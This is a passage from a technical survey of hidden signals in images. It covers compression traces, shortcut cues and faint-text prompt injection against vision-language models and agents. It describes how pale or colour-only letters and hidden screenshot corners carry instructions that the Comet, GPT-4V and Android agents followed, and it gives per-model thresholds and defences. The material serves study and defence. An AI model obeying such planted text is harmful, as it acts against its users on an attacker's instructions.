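|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 37.3% | 63.4% | 78.2% | 2.7 points |
| Altered training pictures | 30.7% | 53.1% | 77.3% | 1.4 points |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 77.2% | 0.8 points |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 points |

The last column gives the difference in accuracy between JPEG settings that favour the right class and settings that favour the wrong ones. The added layer also weakened the resizing traces, although it was trained only on JPEG settings. Stojnić and colleagues say that their remedies don't sacrifice performance, but in this test the two together lowered recognition accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The probe also still identified the JPEG setting more often than the 16.7% expected from guessing.

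### Colour fringes in early self-supervised learning

Networks picked up unnoticed cues before CLIP existed. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network on pairs of small patches from the same photograph to predict in which of eight directions the second patch lay from the first. The task was meant to teach the network about objects, since someone who recognises a cat's ear and chin knows which goes above the other. They left gaps between the patches so that lines running from one to the next wouldn't give away the answer.

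The network found another shortcut. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, so in some cameras the green part of the picture is a little smaller than the red and blue parts. If it is 0.2% smaller, a green edge 500 pixels from the centre is shifted one pixel inward, while at the centre there is no shift. The network can therefore use the shift to estimate where each patch was in the photograph, and work out the direction from one patch to the other without recognising what they show.

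Doersch and colleagues confirmed this by training a network to predict the position of single patches. On the 10% of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed the difference between green and magenta (red plus blue) from every pixel. For example, a pixel of 200, 206, 200 becomes 202, 202, 202. The error rose only to 0.321, so some of the cue remained or the network used other cues. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead blurs only the colour information, a change people hardly notice.

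### Guessing where an image came from

A later case remains disputed. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained networks to tell which of three large web image collections a picture came from. Their best-known result was 84.7% accuracy, compared with an average of 45.4% for 20 machine learning researchers and 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy stayed high when Liu and He added noise, blurred the images or changed the colours, so they concluded that low-level traces were not the main cause.

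Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think the networks relied mostly on traces of resizing. The collections contain images of different sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves patterns that depend on the original size. They gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of the DataComp collection, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the researchers shrank all images to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged them to the usual 224 by 224, accuracy on real images fell from about 85% to about 70%.

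The textures are good evidence that resizing influences the answers. They don't rule out a role for content, and 70% is still far above chance. Shrinking pictures also removes real detail, so the drop may overstate the effect of resizing traces.

### Why a hidden message is harder to keep

Traces of compression and camera model are easier for an encoder to detect than a message in the last bits, because they affect the whole picture and carry little information. JPEG applies the same rounding rules to all 16,384 blocks of a 1024 by 1024 image, so an encoder can combine weak evidence from all of them. Some of that evidence remains after the image is shrunk. Identifying one of six compression settings takes about 2.6 bits and identifying one of 88 cameras takes about 6.5, whereas a 1,000-character text takes 8,000 bits, each stored in its own pixel value.

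CLIP's 768-entry vector, stored at 16 bits per entry, has 12,288 bits, so it couldn't hold the 1,048,576 bits of a full red channel even if it recorded nothing about the picture. Assistants usually pass a vector for each patch to the language model, which leaves more room, but training would still have to create features for the message, and training on captions doesn't reward such features. In the experiment by Stojnić and colleagues, even JPEG traces nearly disappeared from the features once they no longer helped to predict the label.

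## Faint text that models read and people miss

JPEG traces survive in CLIP's features partly because they affect the whole picture. Faint writing also changes many pixels together, and current vision-language models can transcribe it word for word even when the letters are so pale that someone glancing at the screen would probably miss them. The models read this text as they read any other writing in a picture, without the key or pixel order needed to read an LSB message.

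The security risk is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text in material that a model will process, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction from its user. The image scaling attack on Gemini CLI was one example, but pale letters can also carry such an instruction without any resizing.

### A white picture and a yellow page

An early public case dates from October 2023, soon after OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload pictures to GPT-4V. Riley Goodside, an engineer known for his experiments with prompts, posted a picture that looked plain white but contained an instruction in off-white letters, which GPT-4V followed. This single demonstration shows that the model could read such text, but not how reliably.

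Two years later, the browser maker Brave found the same weakness in a rival browser, Perplexity's Comet. Comet has an assistant that can open pages, act in accounts where the user is logged in, and answer questions about screenshots the user takes of a page. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib report that they hid instructions on a page in faint light blue letters on a yellow background, and that the assistant treated them as commands. Blue contributes only about 7% of luminance, so letters that differ from their background mainly in blue can be hard to notice on the screen even when their pixel values are clearly different.

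Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether Comet's model read the letters itself, because the browser's code isn't public. A separate optical character recognition (OCR) program, which turns pictures of text into characters, may have read them. The case is therefore weak evidence about vision encoders, but the danger to the user is the same either way. Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1, 2025 and published it on October 21. Willison notes in a blog entry, also titled *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, that Brave's post doesn't make clear whether Perplexity fixed the problem.

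Chaikin and Sahib also found that another AI browser, Fellou, followed instructions in ordinary visible text on a page the user had only asked it to open. Faint text hides the attack from the user, but the attack works because the assistant doesn't separate the user's request from the text on the page.

### Text at 2% opacity on Android phones

The most detailed measurements of faint text come from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*. They studied agents that operate an Android phone for its user. At each step, the agent takes a screenshot, sends it to a vision-language model and performs the tap or typing that the model chooses. Another app on the phone can draw a transparent layer over the screen, and anything in that layer also appears in the screenshot.

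Zhang and colleagues put a harmless English phrase in this layer at five levels of opacity, from 2% to 20%, and tested six models 20 times at each level. The models missed the phrase in four of the 600 trials. Qwen3-VL-Plus missed it once, at 2%, and AutoGLM-Phone, a small model built for phones, missed it twice at 2% and once at 5%. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time.

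This is much better evidence of reading than Pathade's 24.3%, because the models had to extract the text itself. But the phrase was ordinary English, so a model could have guessed letters it couldn't make out. And with only 20 trials per cell, a model that reads the text 86% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right.

Opacity determines how far each pixel value moves from the background towards the colour of the text:

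new value = (1 − α) × background + α × text

Text drawn at opacity α changes each pixel value by α times the difference between the text and background colours. At 2% opacity, the change can't exceed 0.02 × 255 = 5.1, or about five steps. Black text lowers a white background from 255 to 250 and a grey one from 200 to 196.

People can probably see a five-step difference under good conditions. By the sRGB formula, going from 255 to 250 lowers the light by 4.4%, which is above all the DICOM thresholds quoted earlier, even the one for a very dim screen. Black text at 5% opacity on white lowers the light by about 11%. Zhang and colleagues describe text at 2% to 5% opacity as invisible, but they did not test this with people and rely on a 1968 study of striped patterns. Thin letters on a phone are harder to see than wide stripes, but many users would probably find the text if someone told them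 where to look.

Some pixels in a phone screenshot never appear on the screen, because the screenshot is a full rectangle while the screen has rounded corners and often a cut-out for the camera. On a Google Pixel 4, the hidden strip 12 pixels below the top edge is nearly 80 pixels wide. All five agents in the study read a short command placed in such corners, where the user could not see it.

Zhang and colleagues also combined planted text with other weaknesses in an agent called AppAgent and got it to run a harmless command on the computer controlling the phone. The attack requires a malicious app on the phone, and they studied only open-source agents.

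### Why letters survive where last bits fail

A faint letter and an LSB message can change pixel values by similar amounts, but the letter repeats its change across neighbouring pixels. Suppose a letter has an upright stroke 4 pixels wide and 30 pixels tall, 5 steps darker than its surroundings, in a photograph whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 steps. Averaging the stroke's 120 pixels reduces the noise to 2/√120 ≈ 0.18 steps, so the stroke stands out by 27 times the noise. A last bit moves its pixel by at most one step, half the noise, and neighbouring pixels don't repeat it, so averaging doesn't help. A program can still read the bit by checking whether the pixel value is odd or even, but it is hard for an encoder that works with weighted sums to detect.

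The same thing happens in the patch embedding. In the earlier CLIP example, one red step changed an entry of the vector by 0.00073, and a message that filled the red channel changed it by about 0.007. Where the upright stroke crosses a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, it covers 56 pixels, or 168 colour values, and moves each of them by 5 steps in the same direction. If the layer has a set of weights that matches such a line, the effects add up:

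168 × 5 × 0.00073 ≈ 0.6

That is nearly 90 times the effect of the LSB message. Image networks commonly learn weights like these because lines and edges help them recognise almost anything.

Faint letters also survive image processing that destroys data hidden in the last bits of pixel values. Suppose software halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels. In a block inside the stroke, all four pixels are 5 steps darker than the background, so their average is too. The stroke shrinks from 4 by 30 pixels to 2 by 15 but stays just as dark.

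JPEG compression also leaves enough of the stroke for a model to read. Suppose the stroke is 5 levels darker than the background and runs from top to bottom through an 8 by 8 block, covering 32 of the 64 pixels. Under the JPEG formula, it lowers the block's coefficient for average brightness by 32 × 5 / 8 = 20. At quality 75, widely used software rounds this coefficient to a multiple of 8, so most of the change remains.

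Training is probably the main reason models can read faint text. Assistants learn from documents, street signs and screenshots, where the correct answer often depends on what the writing says. Writing also tolerates errors, because a letter with a few wrong pixels keeps its shape, and spelling and grammar help the model identify letters it can't make out. In an LSB message, by contrast, a single wrong bit can turn an A into a C.

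Faint text holds much less data than the last bits of an image's pixels. If each letter takes up 20 by 30 pixels, an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has room for about 1,700 characters, compared with 393,216 in the last bits of its three channels. HiDDeN's networks also lost capacity by repeating each bit across the picture to withstand cropping.

### Letters one step high

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest change at which each model could read text. Besides transparent text, they tested letters that differ from their surroundings only in colour, using JPEG's colour system, which stores brightness, a blue difference (Cb) and a red difference (Cr) separately. The table gives the smallest successful change on the scale from 0 to 255. A percentage in brackets means the model succeeded in only that share of trials.

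| | Transparent text | Text in Cb | Text in Cr | Icon in Cb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 (35%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 2 (10%) | 1 (30%) | 4 |
| GLM-4V | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 2 (30%) | 6 (15%) | 3 (20%) | 21 (35%) |

If these figures are right, four models can read letters that differ from the background by a single step, the same amount that LSB replacement changes a pixel. A one-step difference is therefore large enough for a model to read if the altered pixels form letters.

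The colour results are the best evidence that models can read something people can't see. In the usual JPEG conversion, one step in Cb changes blue by 1.77 steps and green by 0.34. On a light grey of 200, rounding turns this into two steps of blue and none of green. This raises the luminance by about 0.16%, far less than the smallest change in brightness people can see. People might still notice the slight change in hue over a large area, but the eye is poor at seeing fine detail in colour.

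All the models needed larger changes to recognise the icon than to read text in the same channel. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, needed 15 steps for the icon and 2 for text. This fits the idea that models are especially good at reading because their training includes so much writing. The comparison is uncertain, however, because the study's main text describes the icon as the WeChat logo and the appendix describes it as a QR code. The rows for GLM-4V and Qwen3-VL-Plus are also identical in all seven columns in the original table, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The one-step results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

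### How reading falls with size and contrast

Models have more trouble reading small letters than text with moderately reduced contrast. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. They told four models to follow the instructions in each image, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had complied. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with at some of the twelve font sizes.

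| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Request typed as text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

Compliance is an indirect measure of reading, since a model can read a harmful request and refuse it. GPT-4o's low compliance at 20 pixels therefore doesn't show that it couldn't read the letters. It is more useful to compare font sizes within each column, where compliance rises steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then levels off. Most lower-case letters in a 6-pixel font are only about 3 pixels tall, which leaves little shape to recognise.

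Halving the contrast at 20 pixels made little difference. Claude's compliance fell from 18.0% to 14.9%, while Mistral's rose from 74.5% to 75.4%. Changes this small are within the variation between runs, since Qwen3-VL scored 48.2% on the 20-pixel images in one experiment and 43.4% on the unaltered 20-pixel images in another. At half contrast, the letters still differ from the background by about 128 steps, 25 times as much as black text on white at 2% opacity, so the experiment did not test very faint text.

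Heavy blur cut Claude's compliance to 0.7% and Mistral's to 26.7%. Tilting the text by 30 degrees, which barely changes its contrast, also cut compliance, to 8.3% for Claude and 37.7% for Mistral. This supports the explanation based on familiar shapes, because most writing in training images is probably close to horizontal.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also used two separate models that turn both pictures and text into vectors, and measured the distance between the vector of each image and that of the same words as text. With one of these models, JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels. All the vectors have length 1, so the distance *d* corresponds to a similarity of

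1 − d²/2

which is about 0.20 at 6 pixels and 0.41 at 28. The picture of a sentence therefore becomes more like the sentence itself as the letters grow. The distance tracked compliance across the twelve font sizes in all four target models. It can't be a direct measure of legibility, though, because it kept falling after compliance had levelled off.

Text is harder to read against a photograph. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in everyday photographs and counted how often GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, obeyed them instead of describing the picture. With bright purple letters, the model obeyed 38% of the time at the largest of five font sizes, 10% at two-thirds of that size, and never at one-third.

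They then gave each letter the average colour of the background behind it and made it slightly lighter or darker:

| Difference from the average background | Lighter letters | Darker letters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0% | 5% |
| 10 steps | 15% | 9% |
| 20 steps | 19% | 11% |

These rates are much lower than those on phone screens. The model was older, it had to follow the text's instructions instead of just extracting the text, and a photograph's texture makes faint strokes harder to read. The best results under these stealth conditions, up to 64%, came from single-colour letters on large, even areas.

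The offset also doesn't measure the full contrast between text and a photograph. When Nagaraja and colleagues spread the text over several areas, 12% to 20% of attempts succeeded with offsets between 0 and 5 steps. Even a letter in the exact average colour of the grass or brickwork behind it leaves a trace, because it replaces the texture with a smooth, letter-shaped patch.

### Whether models see more finely than people

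Three studies from 2025 tested related abilities, and they mostly suggest that models don't simply have sharper vision than people, even though the results above encourage that belief.

In their tests of 45 encoders, Cai and colleagues gave each encoder a faint pattern and a plain grey image and measured the angle between the two feature vectors:

difference = (1/π) × arccos( F₁·F₂ / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖) )

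A difference of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction. If an encoder worked like human vision, patterns at the human threshold would all give about the same small difference, and stronger patterns would give a larger one. Cai and colleagues tested this at contrasts from half to twice the threshold. None of the encoders followed the human curve closely, and for some the difference was zero at most points near the curve.

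The encoders did better with patterns that people can easily see. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly matched people in how one pattern hides another, possibly because training photographs contain many overlapping patterns but few barely visible ones on a plain background.

The study also shows that people can detect some large, regular patterns with less contrast than a one-step change in all three channels makes on the grey background it used. That background corresponds to a pixel value of about 137, where such a step changes the light by about 1.6%.

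*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* put similar patterns to eight open models that answer in words. The images contained noise filtered to a particular spatial frequency, at 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8, or about 0.005 apart. The researchers asked whether there was a pattern in the image, using 25 different wordings and ten images for each combination. They then fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers:

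P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/a)^b)

Here *c* is the contrast, and *a* and *b* set the position and steepness of the curve. The threshold is the contrast at which *P* reaches 50%.

None of the models matched human sensitivity. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's sensitivity curve was the closest in shape to the human one, with a correlation of 0.86, but was among the furthest from it in overall level. The models fell short mostly at low spatial frequencies, where people are most sensitive. Some models did better than people at high frequencies, which makes sense because they have no lens to blur fine detail.

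Changing the wording changed the answers to the same images, most of all in the InternVL2.5 models. A threshold based on "yes" answers therefore depends partly on how readily a model answers "yes". The curve can't correct for this because it is fixed at *P* = 0 at zero contrast, which is right only if a model never reports a pattern in a plain grey image.

The weakest pattern had a contrast of 0.5%, so the test could reveal little about thresholds below that. Rounding may also have erased the weakest patterns. If the images were ordinary 8-bit files made for the same 400-candela display that Cai and colleagues assumed, one step in pixel value on this background was a contrast of about 2.3%. Any pattern weaker than about half of that would have become plain grey before the model received it.

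The researchers adapted the test for CLIP and SigLIP 2 by checking which of two captions each model matched more closely to the image. Both were more sensitive than the models that answer in words. This agrees with *Grid2Matrix*, in which encoders kept detail that the complete models couldn't report.

The largest study, by Chen and colleagues, also found models far behind people at noticing changes. Its dataset contains 489,065 altered pictures made from 21,598 originals. The changes include blur, noise, JPEG compression, a different camera angle, and text overlaid at strengths from 1% to 50%. The model compares an original with increasingly altered versions until it reports a difference. To guard against lucky guesses, it must also give a consistent explanation and notice the next stronger versions. Twelve people with normal eyesight provided the human comparison.

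In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for blind spots in four encoders by changing the contrast of 50 photographs. People noticed the change at about level 6 out of 50, but the encoders' features were slightly closer to the original at level 10 than at level 5. One large encoder's features were about as close at level 20 as at level 5. The differences in similarity were only about half a percent, so the features barely changed while the picture changed visibly.

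These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models in the faint-text tests include Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. Searches found no comparable contrast thresholds for the leading models of 2026.

### Why models can miss contrast and still read faint text

The two sets of results measure different abilities. Reading requires a model to recognise shapes that appeared many times in its training data. The contrast studies tested models on filtered noise, which has no familiar shape, or on small differences between two photographs, which captions rarely mention. A model can therefore be excellent at reading and poor at the contrast tasks.

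Whether people miss text that a model can read also depends on the viewing conditions. In a vision laboratory, people know that a pattern may appear, look straight at it and have time to decide. A phone user is looking for a button or reading a message and has no reason to examine an empty area. Glare makes faint text even harder to see. Suppose a phone shows white at 400 candelas per square metre and daylight reflected by the glass adds another 400. The contrast of black text at 2% opacity then falls from 4.4% to 2.2%, but the screenshot is unchanged.

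These reasons probably explain why people miss much faint text that their eyes could detect. Text that differs only slightly in colour may be impossible for people to see, and text behind a rounded corner certainly is. None of the studies showed the same faint text to people and models, so nobody has measured how large the gap is. Such a test should include both people who know there may be hidden text and people who don't, because expecting it could make a large difference.

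### Defences against faint text

The measures that destroy LSB messages do little against faint text. Randomizing the last bit of every pixel value leaves a five-step letter almost unchanged, and so does ordinary JPEG compression. Hiding the 120-pixel stroke from the earlier example would take random noise with a standard deviation of about 5 × √120 ≈ 55 steps, which would ruin the picture. Shrinking the image removes small letters but also makes legitimate small print illegible.

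A contrast check is more promising. W3C's accessibility guidelines already define a contrast ratio for text:

ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guidelines ask for at least 4.5 for ordinary text. Black text on white at 2% opacity has a ratio of 1.04. A system could look for text in the image, measure the ratio, and warn the user or withhold the text from the model if the ratio is very low. Some honest text would set off the check too, such as watermarks and greyed-out buttons. The check would also need a separate test for colour, because letters can differ in blue while having almost the same luminance.

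Zhang and colleagues suggest increasing the contrast of every screenshot before the model receives it, so that faint text either becomes visible or washes out. For example, multiplying each value's distance from white by 20 turns 250 into 155, which makes the letters easy for people to see. But the model can then read them more easily too, so this helps only if a person or a detection program inspects the result. Zhang and colleagues call such measures partial protection and give no success rates for them. An agent can also black out the corner pixels that the display doesn't show.

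Balakrishnan and colleagues propose using the distance between image and text vectors to estimate how dangerous an image is. Their evidence is averages over 1,000 images at each font size, which don't show that the distance can sort individual images. Anyone using the method must also already know the hidden words to compare them with the picture.

All these checks can miss something, so it is more reliable to treat any text in an image as untrusted, whether it is faint or clear. The assistant can report the text, but the text shouldn't be able to trigger an action. Chaikin and Sahib blame the attacks on browsers that pass page content to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. They recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that an assistant opens sites or reads email only when the user explicitly asks it to.

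Models can also read an instruction without obeying it. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests when they were presented as text, but with no more than 8.1% when presented as images, whatever the font size or background. Mistral Large 3, however, complied with about three-quarters of the image requests at any readable size.

Trail of Bits recommends asking the user to approve sensitive actions, but this helps only if the planted text can't influence when the system asks. Zhang and colleagues warn that many agents leave this decision to the model, which may treat a payment as routine because the altered screenshot describes it that way. The system should instead decide based on what the action does, such as sending money or sharing a password, regardless of how the model interprets the screen.
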